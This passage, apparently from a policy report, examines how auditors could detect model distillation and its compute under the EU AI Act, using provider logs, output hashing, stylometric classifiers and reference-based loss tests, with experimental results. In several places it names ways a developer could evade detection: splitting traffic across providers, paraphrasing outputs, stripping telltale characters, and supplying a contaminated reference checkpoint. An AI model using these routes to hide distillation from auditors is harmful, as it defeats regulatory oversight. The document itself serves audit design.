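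Other accusers provide some support. OpenAI is a second provider with its own logs, and according to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The joint advisory is harder to count as separate evidence, because at least part of it matches what Anthropic had already published. For example, the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

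### How much compute 151 million exchanges took

Anthropic doesn't give token counts or the size of its models, so the compute behind the Alibaba campaign can only be estimated. Suppose that every exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and that the teacher had 200 billion active parameters. The campaign would then have produced about $3.0 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, which would take

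$$2 \times (200 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.0 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about 1 per cent of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, even if Alibaba used every exchange to make training data for a single model. If all of it counted towards the hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters, the reported figure would rise from $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The Commission's 30 per cent margin is about seven times that increase.

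The assumption most likely to be badly wrong is that prompts are short. Anthropic says the campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks, in which a model may read a lot of code before each answer. With 20,000 prompt tokens per exchange, the total would be $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 13 per cent of the threshold. The real figure would probably be lower, because providers often store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text appears again. Processing prompts could still push a student model over the threshold if it was already close. The output alone would reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP only if each answer averaged about 166,000 tokens.

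The same data could make a large difference to what the student can do. The Alibaba campaign produced nearly 190 times as many exchanges as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A regulator could therefore have good reason to worry about such a campaign even when there is almost no reason to change the reported compute.

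Prices suggest that this will often be true of closed teachers. In June 2026, Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, gave the price of recent Claude Opus models as $25 per million output tokens. At that price, the estimated output of the Alibaba campaign would cost about $7.5 million. The 15-trillion-token pool in the earlier example would cost $375 million, compared with an estimated $22 million to rent chips to generate it. Fraudulent accounts and shared subscriptions can lower the price of a closed service, but a developer that needs trillions of tokens has a strong incentive to run its own teacher.

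### What one provider can't see

No outside provider has logs when a developer runs the teacher model itself, which it can do with its own models and any model whose weights it can download. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. If Moonshot ran it on its own chips, OpenAI would have no record of the requests, and an auditor would have to rely on cluster logs and cloud bills.

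When transcripts are resold, the provider's log of a conversation points to the user who originally had it, not to the company that later bought a copy. The volume and timing of that user's requests may look normal because the user was an ordinary customer. For transcripts like those SenseTime allegedly bought, the useful records are the seller's invoices and delivery files.

Developers can also spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so each one sees only part of them. Pressure from one provider may move the traffic elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Such a switch would look like the end of the campaign in Anthropic's logs.

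Because of these gaps, an auditor can't conclude from a low count of requests that a developer used little synthetic data, or even little from that provider's models. A high count is more informative, but it supports a correction only after the auditor has linked the outputs to the student model's training data.

### What a regulator would need from the logs

For each group of linked accounts, a regulator mainly needs the same details as in the sample generation record, including the teacher's version and total token counts. The provider's token count is especially useful for hidden reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, so a developer that counted only the text it received could underestimate how much the teacher generated.

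Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. Basic records of the Alibaba campaign would take up about 15 gigabytes at 100 bytes per exchange, and the text of the answers about 1.2 terabytes at the assumed 2,000 tokens each. A provider could reasonably keep the totals for several years and the text for a shorter time. The US advisory covers activity that began almost two years before its publication, so logs that a provider deletes after a month or two would often be gone before an audit began.

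Privacy is a stronger reason to limit retention. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no prompts or answers, and Anthropic found that a biology research platform had used such a service to hide its content. Providers can make retention a condition of access, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But the exchanges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi relayed to Claude included sensitive information from their users, many of whom did not know Anthropic would receive it. Giving complete logs to a regulator, let alone to rival providers, would expose that information again.

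Hashes could help link the provider's outputs to the student's training data without exposing much text. The provider would divide each answer into short overlapping passages, perhaps 20 words long, and store a hash of each, made with a secret key. An auditor with access to the student's training data could have passages from it hashed with the same key and count the matches. Many matches, not counting quotations, standard code and anything already on the public web, would be strong evidence that the provider's outputs had entered the dataset. A check of the training run, like the one Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose, could then show whether the developer trained the student on that dataset.

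The provider would have to hash the answers it sent. The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld reports that the agencies advise against telling those customers. Running the normal teacher on the same prompts later would therefore produce different text. SecureWorld also warns that a provider could mistake a large honest customer for a distiller, so the provider should record the reason for each alteration and let the customer challenge it.

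It isn't clear who could demand these records. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from the developer of the model it is examining, but doesn't seem to cover another company that ran the teacher. The US agencies want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share intelligence, but haven't specified who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. An EU regulator could start by asking the student's developer to authorise its providers to release the account totals. That would work only if the developer had bought answers openly rather than through false accounts.

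Matching would also work poorly if the developer used a second model to rewrite the answers before training, because few 20-word passages would remain intact. The auditor would then have to look for the teacher's influence in the student model itself.

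## Testing the text a model writes

The least demanding tests need only answers from the student and the candidate teachers. The simplest is to ask the student what model it is.

### Models that give another model's name

After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* takes this as a sign that Moonshot trained the model on data from Anthropic. Kimi K3 sometimes makes the same claim in English. But Zhong reports in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, which is poor evidence that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek.

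A model answers "Who made you?" by predicting likely text, so the answer depends partly on which names were common in its training data. Zhong searched the pre-training corpus of OLMo-3, an open model, and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Before any instruction training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 claimed to be GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers to identity questions. After Zhong fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by people, the share rose to 45.5 per cent. These claims would have misled an auditor who took them as proof of fine-tuning on GPT's outputs.

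Training on answers from a real teacher can cause slips too. Zhong replaced the human answers with Claude Sonnet 4's, after removing any that named a model or a company, and the share of Claude claims was 52.8 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent with the human answers. GPT-4o's answers had a similar effect, but those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect. The likely explanation is that OLMo-3 had already learned from web text how older Claude and GPT models write and what they call themselves. This would also explain why the fine-tuned models usually named an older, more famous member of the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself.

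The experiment was small, with one training run per setting and 22 identity questions. Still, it shows that a model can slip without having learned from a teacher, and that using a teacher doesn't always cause a slip. Developers can also train a model to give the right name. On 28 July 2026, the Spanish-language technology site RedUSERS reported in a headline that Kimi had stopped presenting itself as Claude (*Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude*). If that is correct, an auditor who first asked Kimi in August would have missed the clue.

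### Turning slips and similarity into a score

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* tried to measure distillation in two ways. The first was an automated search, starting from 50 examples, for prompts that make a model contradict its own identity. The strict score counted only answers in which the model claimed to be another known model, which DeepSeek-V3 did 25 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 7 per cent when prompts that already contained an identity-related word were also excluded, so the wording of the prompts may have caused many of these answers.

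The paper also reports that base models, which have had only pre-training, show more distillation than the instruction-trained versions. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.208 and the instruction-trained version 0.001. But the instruction-trained version can't have had less distillation in its training history, because it is made from the base version and inherits everything that version learned. It more likely scored lower because Alibaba's later training taught the model its own name.

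For the second measure, another AI model rated how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24.

These scores have no known baseline, because two models that never learned from each other will still give similar answers to a maths problem, and nobody knows what they should score. The researchers tested whether copying raises the score by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three, but a model trained on the test questions will naturally resemble the reference answers to them. An auditor could use the ranking to decide which model to examine first, but couldn't use a score of 4.10 to work out how many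 tokens of a teacher's output the model was trained on.

### Recognising the writer

Other researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which model wrote a text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers from each model to predict the source, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

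The researchers then altered the texts and retrained the classifier on the altered versions.

| Version of the text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 |
| Words in random order | 88.9 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1 |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1 |

Word choice alone evidently accounts for much of the difference between models' text. For example, GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The result for paraphrases is less reassuring than it looks, because an auditor would need to know that the developer had paraphrased the text, and how, before retraining the classifier this way.

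Classifiers also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on older versions of five model families. It was right 99.6 per cent of the time on those versions and 72.0 per cent on newer ones.

A classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text won't necessarily identify that model's teacher. The student usually isn't among the classifier's options, so the classifier picks the option with the most similar writing. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training set, it attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Distillation might explain this, but so might similar training data or developers' similar ideas of what makes an answer helpful.

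Resemblance also doesn't show which model was distilled from the other. When ChatGPT was left out and Microsoft's Phi-4 was included, the classifier attributed 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Phi-4 came out later and relied heavily on synthetic data, so if distillation explains the match, Phi-4 was the student.

Sun and colleagues show that fine-tuning passes on a teacher model's traits to its student. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9 per cent of the time. However, that classifier had learned from the students' own answers. An auditor has to start from the teachers' answers and match an unfamiliar student to one of the teachers.

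### Matching a student to its teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues studied this harder problem in *Who Taught You That?* (2025). Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the five candidate teachers were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. Each teacher generated training data for summarising, answering questions and following general instructions. For the questions, the teachers also wrote out the reasoning behind the correct answer, and the students learned to produce both the answer and the reasoning.

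Across the experiments, scores for the similarity between a student's answers and each teacher's separated the right teacher from the wrong ones about as well as chance. One method measured how many words the answers shared. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama 3 8B scored 0.54 for similarity to its real teacher and 0.56 for both Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as exact words, also ranked the 70B model above the real teacher.

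The second method picked the teacher that gave the student's text the highest log-likelihood, on the theory that a teacher should score text like its own highly. But Gemma gave film-review summaries by its own student a much lower log-likelihood than summaries by other students. One possible reason is that GPT-2 writes much worse than any of its teachers, so its mistakes may affect the score more than its style does.

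Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. A part-of-speech pattern is a sequence of word types, such as noun, adverb, verb, determiner ("determiner" covers words like "the" and "a"). These two invented sentences have the same pattern throughout:

| Determiner | Noun | Adverb | Verb | Determiner | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | committee | quickly | approved | a | new | budget |
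| A | nurse | carefully | cleaned | the | deep | wound |

They share only "the" and "a", but all four of their four-tag patterns match. "A new committee quickly approved the budget" has the same seven words as the first sentence, so their word counts are identical, but only one of its four patterns matches. A student that learned from one teacher's news summaries and now writes about medicine may share little vocabulary with those summaries but still build its sentences the same way.

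The method has four steps:

1. Tag the words in the teachers' answers and find the 50 most common four-tag patterns across all five teachers.
2. For each answer, record which of the 50 patterns it contains.
3. Train a logistic regression on the teachers' answers. This is a simple classifier that gives each pattern a weight for each teacher and adds up the weights.
4. Apply it to the student's answers, and see which teacher it names.

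The table gives the share of correct attributions, and guessing would give 0.20. "Word sequences" are runs of one to four words. BERT is a neural network that reads the whole text.

| Dataset | Task | BERT | Word sequences | Part-of-speech patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | News summaries | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| PubMed | Medical summaries | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review summaries | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
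| CommonsenseQA | Questions | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | Questions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel | Questions | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The patterns average 0.60 accuracy and the word sequences 0.54, so grammar helps, but less than the failure of the similarity scores might suggest. Wadhwa and colleagues give somewhat different figures in their running text, such as 0.68 for PubMed, so small gaps between the methods mean little. They call the practical implications of these accuracies "a bit unclear".

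About four in ten attributions were wrong. An auditor could collect hundreds of answers and accept the most common attribution, which would work well if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong teachers. But if the classifier keeps making the same mistake, collecting more answers will make the auditor more confident in the wrong attribution.

### Tests on newer models

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on 19 student models for mathematics and 19 for conversation, each with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Only three of the four candidate teachers had taught any of the students. The pattern classifier found the right teacher for 14 of the mathematics students and 11 of the conversation students. But when the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the classifier still wrongly named a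 teacher for 11 of the 19 mathematics students.

Their own method, SCOUT, also uses part-of-speech patterns. It averages each candidate's pattern counts over many answers into a profile, and drops the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $T$. Some candidates have a generic style that is close to everyone's, so SCOUT corrects for this:

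$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to $T$'s profile, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. A low $Z$ means the student is closer to $T$ than the other candidates usually are. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest $Z$, or picks none if the second-lowest $Z$ is too close to the lowest.

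It identified the teacher of 18 of the 19 mathematics students and 15 of the 19 conversation students, and accepted no wrong teacher when the real one was missing. This is a clear improvement, but with no errors in 19 students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

Jang and colleagues also tested 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's small R1 distillations, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all 12 models, on both mathematics and conversation. The older pattern classifier did so for nine models on mathematics and only one on conversation. Because all 12 models were built from the same two distillations, they are weaker evidence than 12 unrelated students would be.

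Ko and colleagues fitted three small add-ons to a language model, one each for the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and checked which add-on made a student's text most probable. The method identified the right family for all six students with known teachers. They then tested released models without assuming that any of them had been distilled. The method attributed 93.8 per cent of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, along with 85.2 per cent of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7 per cent of those from Zhipu's GLM 5.2. It attributed 90.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT.

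The first three results fit Anthropic's accusations against MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. But the method could match texts to only three families, and it also matched Grok 4.7 and four open-weight models to GPT. It can reject a text if none of the add-ons helps to predict it. It rejected about 70 per cent of the texts from two comparison models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, but almost none from the recent Chinese models. That difference suggests distillation, but both comparison models date from 2024, and newer models may have picked up more AI writing from the web without deliberate distillation.

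### What an auditor can do with a match

These tests take little work to run. SCOUT needed at most 100 prompts to identify R1 for all 12 models on the sets where Jang and colleagues measured this, so a regulator could screen dozens of models and use the results to choose which to investigate. If a developer's public summary lists only its own models as teachers but the student's style closely matches Claude's, the auditor has a reason to ask for API bills and generation logs. The match also helps the auditor decide which teachers to include in more intensive tests.

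A match alone doesn't justify changing the compute figure, because it gives no token count. It may not even reveal the teacher's size. Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right one of four Qwen2.5 sizes only 59.8 per cent of the time, and the largest uses about ten times as much compute per token as the smallest.

Later training can also lead an auditor to the wrong teacher. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students a second time, on 800 answers from a different teacher. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 29 of 36 cases after a tenth of this training, and in all 36 after a quarter. At 1,000 tokens an answer, a teacher with 400 billion active parameters would use about $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to generate the whole second set. That is less than a ten-millionth of the generation compute in the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token pool. The attribution might be harder to shift if a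 student had much more teacher text in its pre-training, but the experiment shows that the teacher easiest to detect may not be the one that contributes most to the compute figure.

A teacher can also imitate another model's style. In a follow-up to Zhong's experiment, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, researchers asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write like one another and trained students on the resulting text. The students' style moved about 11 percentage points towards the imitated model, but their claims about their own identity hardly moved towards it. If a student's style and identity claims point to different models, the auditor should keep both models as candidate teachers.

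Detection is least reliable when the candidates include models closely related to the teacher. For seven models trained on R1's outputs, SCOUT correctly picked R1 as the teacher every time. When Jang and colleagues retested each model with the other six added as candidates, SCOUT picked R1 only once. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the student with its own checkpoint from before distillation. That method still picked R1 for six of the seven.

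## Testing the probabilities a model assigns

An auditor with access to the student's token probabilities can give the student an answer written by a candidate teacher and record the probability it assigns to each token. This measures every token of the teacher's text, while text-only fingerprinting can use only the patterns that appear in the student's own answers.

### Membership inference

The oldest test of this kind is membership inference, which is used to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model should have a lower loss on a text it was trained on than on one that was not in its training data.

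A text's loss depends much more on how predictable the text is than on whether the model trained on it. A model will predict a page of multiplication tables almost perfectly even if that page is new to it, while a page of surnames and phone numbers from its training data may still have a high loss. Ranking texts by loss therefore mostly separates easy texts from hard ones. Similarly, text from a teacher that writes plain, repetitive steps will have a low loss under almost any student, including students of other teachers.

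Rawat and colleagues, whose reference-based method is the most developed test of this kind for language models, also tested simply picking the candidate teacher whose text had the lowest loss. They used 19 students with known teachers and four candidates for each. When the test questions were new to the student, this picked the right teacher for only two of the 19, while guessing would have got about five right. This is probably because some other candidate's text was easier for most students to predict.

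The usual remedy is to also measure the loss of a reference model that hasn't trained on the text. Both models will have a low loss on easy text, so subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the effect of the text's difficulty.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much a good reference helps. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents added. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order, without the added documents, so it was an almost perfect reference.

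For documents that the model saw once, scores without a reference were close to useless. Their AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, stayed within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. The near-perfect reference raised the AUC to 0.767, but with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of the unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8 per cent of the training documents. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging these tests by how many training examples they catch at a low false-positive rate, because a test can have a good average score and still never support a confident accusation.

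A larger experiment on reference models produced broadly similar results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models of up to 1 billion parameters. The test's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Collections of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting training at the 5 per cent significance level. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from just before the training stage. An auditor working on a compute figure is interested in collections anyway, since no single document could change the total.

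The experiment also shows that training on similar documents helps a model predict a document it hasn't seen. Loss on research papers that nobody had inserted into the training data still fell by 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Training on a particular paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023 nats. This makes it harder for an author to prove that a company used one specific paper, but it helps an auditor looking for distillation, who rarely has the exact texts the student trained on and only needs to know whether they were like the teacher's.

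### Using the teacher's logs

An auditor also needs to know how often a test would give a positive result for an innocent developer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that this false positive rate usually cannot be established for ordinary text, and that a membership test is not sound proof without it. The exceptions include text to which the owner added random marks before training.

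Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, try to estimate the rate by building models whose training history they know. They assume that the teacher's owner has logs of the suspected queries. The auditor makes 100 copies of a base model, called shadow models, and fine-tunes 50 on the teacher's reasoning for those queries and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher. For each query, the auditor checks whether the suspect's score looks more like the first group's scores or the second's, then adds up the evidence over all the queries.

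The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, suspect models built on Llama 3.2 3B, and 500 queries. The test was weak on single queries, with an AUC of about 0.67, but the totals over all 500 queries separated the distilled models from the independent ones without error.

The result comes with a p-value, an estimate of how often an independent model would match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does:

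$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of independent shadow models and $k$ is the number that score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 shadow models and none scoring as high, $p$ is 1/51, or about 0.02. This is the lowest value 50 shadow models can give, and reaching 0.001 would take 999.

The p-value's reliability depends on how closely the shadow models match the suspect. Chen and Du trained both in the same way, but in practice an auditor usually won't know how the developer trained the suspect. Their independent models all learned from reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show what result the test would give for a model distilled from a different teacher. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training lowered the suspects' scores, but the test still detected all of them.

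This approach would suit a case like Anthropic's, where the provider believes it has the queries. If it works, it also connects the logs to the student's weights, which the logs alone can't do. It doesn't help when the developer itself ran the teacher and kept no record of the prompts.

### The reference-based method

Rawat and colleagues do not use the original prompts. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research. This is relevant because two of their case studies concern OpenAI's competitor DeepSeek and OpenAI's own models.

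Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a reference checkpoint from before the suspected distillation.
2. The auditor collects new prompts. The researchers used two public sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, called s1 and OpenMathInstruct.
3. Every candidate teacher answers the prompts, with its reasoning trace if it provides one. The auditor cuts each answer off at 2,048 tokens so that differences in length don't decide the result.
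4. The auditor measures the average loss of each answer under the student, $L_S$, and under the reference, $L_R$.
5. Each candidate $T$ gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$f(T) = -\bigl(L_S(T) - L_R(T)\bigr).$$

6. The highest score identifies the most likely teacher. The gap between the two highest scores is called the margin.
7. The auditor reports distillation only if the margin is clearly above a threshold, calibrated on students with known teachers, and only if both sets of prompts point to the same teacher.

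Suppose there are two candidates, with these losses in nats per token:

| Candidate | Student loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Teacher B | 1.05 | 1.30 | 0.25 |

The auditor would pick A using the reference-based score, because the loss on A's text fell twice as far from the reference to the student as the loss on B's text. Using raw loss, the auditor would pick B, because the student predicts B's text slightly better, but that text was already easy for the reference. A drop of 0.50 nats means that the student gives A's tokens about 1.65 times the probability the reference gave them, compared with 1.28 times for B's.

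B's score is positive even if the student never saw any of B's text, because learning to solve mathematics problems makes everyone's solutions more predictable. A positive score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the auditor has to look at the margin between A's and B's scores. Here the margin is 0.25. The researchers' best single threshold for their own students was 0.067, so this set of prompts would point to A. If the second set pointed to B, or to A by only 0.03, the auditor would report no detection.

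### How well it names the teacher

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.3 70B. They kept the 19 students that improved on two mathematics tests. The candidate teachers also included Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers had not used to train any of the students.

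The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, even when the test prompts were about programming and the students had trained on mathematics. It also correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all seven public models in the main test, from a list of ten candidates that included Claude, o1 and o3. Six of the seven were DeepSeek's R1 distillations, and the other was s1.1-32B. The second result is stronger evidence because the researchers didn't know the prompts or settings that the public models' developers had used.

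The signal appears very early. In one experiment, the method could identify the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples. At no more than 2,048 tokens each, a teacher with 400 billion active parameters would have used at most

$$2 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (32 \times 2{,}048) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

to generate them, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. A developer could therefore fail this test honestly and completely without its compute figure changing in any digit it reports.

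The method can fail when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. When the researchers removed R1's traces and scored only its final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Those models had learned to write a long trace before answering, so an answer directly after the question probably looked nothing like their training text.

The method doesn't always need traces. The Llama students had trained on ordinary answers without traces, and the method still identified their teacher. But the auditor needs to test the same kind of text that the developer trained on. For a closed teacher, that could be a summary of the reasoning, or traces that the developer extracted with special prompts. The teacher's provider could help by giving the auditor examples of what the suspected accounts received.

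Special formatting causes a similar mismatch. When the researchers told Llama to answer in a heavily customised style and trained four students on its answers, the method identified the teacher of only two. It identified the teacher of a third after they gave each candidate a few of the student's own answers to imitate. They didn't test what happens when one model writes the answers and another rewrites them, so the method might then identify the writer, the rewriter or neither.

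The choice of reference matters too. For students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a larger instruction-trained Llama was as good a reference as the student's own earlier version. But when the reference had only been pre-trained, the method never identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. The difference between that reference and the student presumably included everything the student had learned from instruction training, which obscured the teacher's influence.

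### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Naming the best candidate is the easier task because the true teacher is always among the candidates. In a real audit, the teacher may not be on the list, or there may be no teacher, so the result depends on the threshold for declaring a match.

The researchers tested each student with both sets of prompts, once with the real teacher on the list and once without it. The threshold of 0.067 gave the right decision in 65 of 76 cases (85.5 per cent) for their own students. The same threshold was right in only 15 of 28 cases (53.6 per cent) for the seven public models. The real teacher was on the list in half of the cases, so always deciding that the teacher was listed would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

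The researchers then set the threshold again under two conditions. In the first, they held back one student at a time, so the others still included some with the same teacher. In the second, they held back all of one teacher's students, as if that teacher were new. In the table, a false call means that the method named another candidate after the researchers had removed the real teacher from the list.

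| Real teacher | Students detected | False calls, familiar teacher | False calls, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write reasoning traces and leave a strong signal. Llama doesn't write them, and its margins were usually too small to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch Llama's students would make it too lenient for students of the reasoning models, where even a wrong candidate can lead by a fair margin. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three teachers.

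Recalibrating helped with the public models. When the researchers tested each of the seven models using a threshold set on the other six, they got 26 of 28 decisions right, detected six models and made no false calls. They missed s1.1-32B. R1 ranked first for that model on both sets of prompts, but on one set the margin was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176. All seven models had the same teacher, so these results are for a teacher already used in calibration.

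An auditor who suspects a particular teacher could fine-tune a few small students on its outputs and use them to set a threshold for that teacher. This would take little data or hardware, since each of the researchers' students needed about 1,000 answers and two graphics processors. But a threshold set on small students may not suit a much larger student.

### An outside retest

Jang and colleagues, who developed a competing method called SCOUT, retested the reference-based method on their own 19 mathematics students, which closely resembled the original 19, and detected 11. When the real teacher was missing from the list, they got three false calls with a threshold set on students with other base models, and ten with a threshold set on students of other teachers. These results are worse than the original ones, but the pattern is the same, with far more false calls for a new teacher.

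They also applied it to the 12 public descendants of R1 distillations on which they had tested SCOUT. With mathematics prompts and a reference from before the distillation, the method identified R1 as the teacher for all 12. With everyday conversation prompts, it identified R1 for none of them using one set of prompts and for four using another. Prompts about code had worked in the original study, but code, like mathematics, calls for step-by-step reasoning. An auditor should therefore use prompts in the subjects where the developer probably used the teacher, and should give little weight to a negative result from general conversation.

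When Jang and colleagues used the wrong checkpoint, the R1 distillation itself, as the reference, the method identified R1 for only three of the 12 on mathematics prompts. Both the reference and the student had learned from R1, so subtracting one loss from the other removed most of the signal.

A developer could exploit this by giving the auditor a "clean" checkpoint that had already learned from the teacher. Hashes sent during training would at least confirm when the developer saved that checkpoint. With a full series of checkpoints, the auditor could compare each one with the next, find the stage when the student became more like the teacher, and ask for the generation records of the datasets used in that stage. Those records could lead to a correction.

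### Unusual characters in o1 and o3 text

Rawat and colleagues also found a signal specific to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, in the special characters they use. Unicode text can contain a character such as the bullet "•" directly, while ASCII text, which has only 128 basic characters, can represent it with the code `\u2022`.

The auditor takes 100 answers from o1 and makes two versions of each, one with the original characters and one with the codes. The auditor then measures how much the codes raise the student's loss and subtracts the increase in the reference's loss. If the student learned from o1, it should assign unusually high probability to the original characters, so the difference should be positive.

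The signal was positive for all four student models that the researchers trained on o1's outputs, at 0.057 to 0.073 nats. Seven of the nine comparison models, none of which the researchers expected to have learned from o1, were within 0.01 of zero. But one Gemma model scored 0.037 and another scored −0.073. The second is as far from zero as the highest-scoring student, though in the opposite direction, so differences of this size can evidently have causes other than training on o1's outputs. The researchers treat the signal as a clue to use alongside other evidence, which seems right.

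Special characters could help detect distillation when o1's traces are unavailable, because they also appear in o1's summaries and answers. But a developer could remove this signal with a few lines of code that replace the characters in its training data.

### Three suspected students

The researchers finally tried both tests on released models whose teachers, if any, are unknown.

| Student | Reference | Candidates at or near the top |
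|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GPT-OSS-20B and 120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

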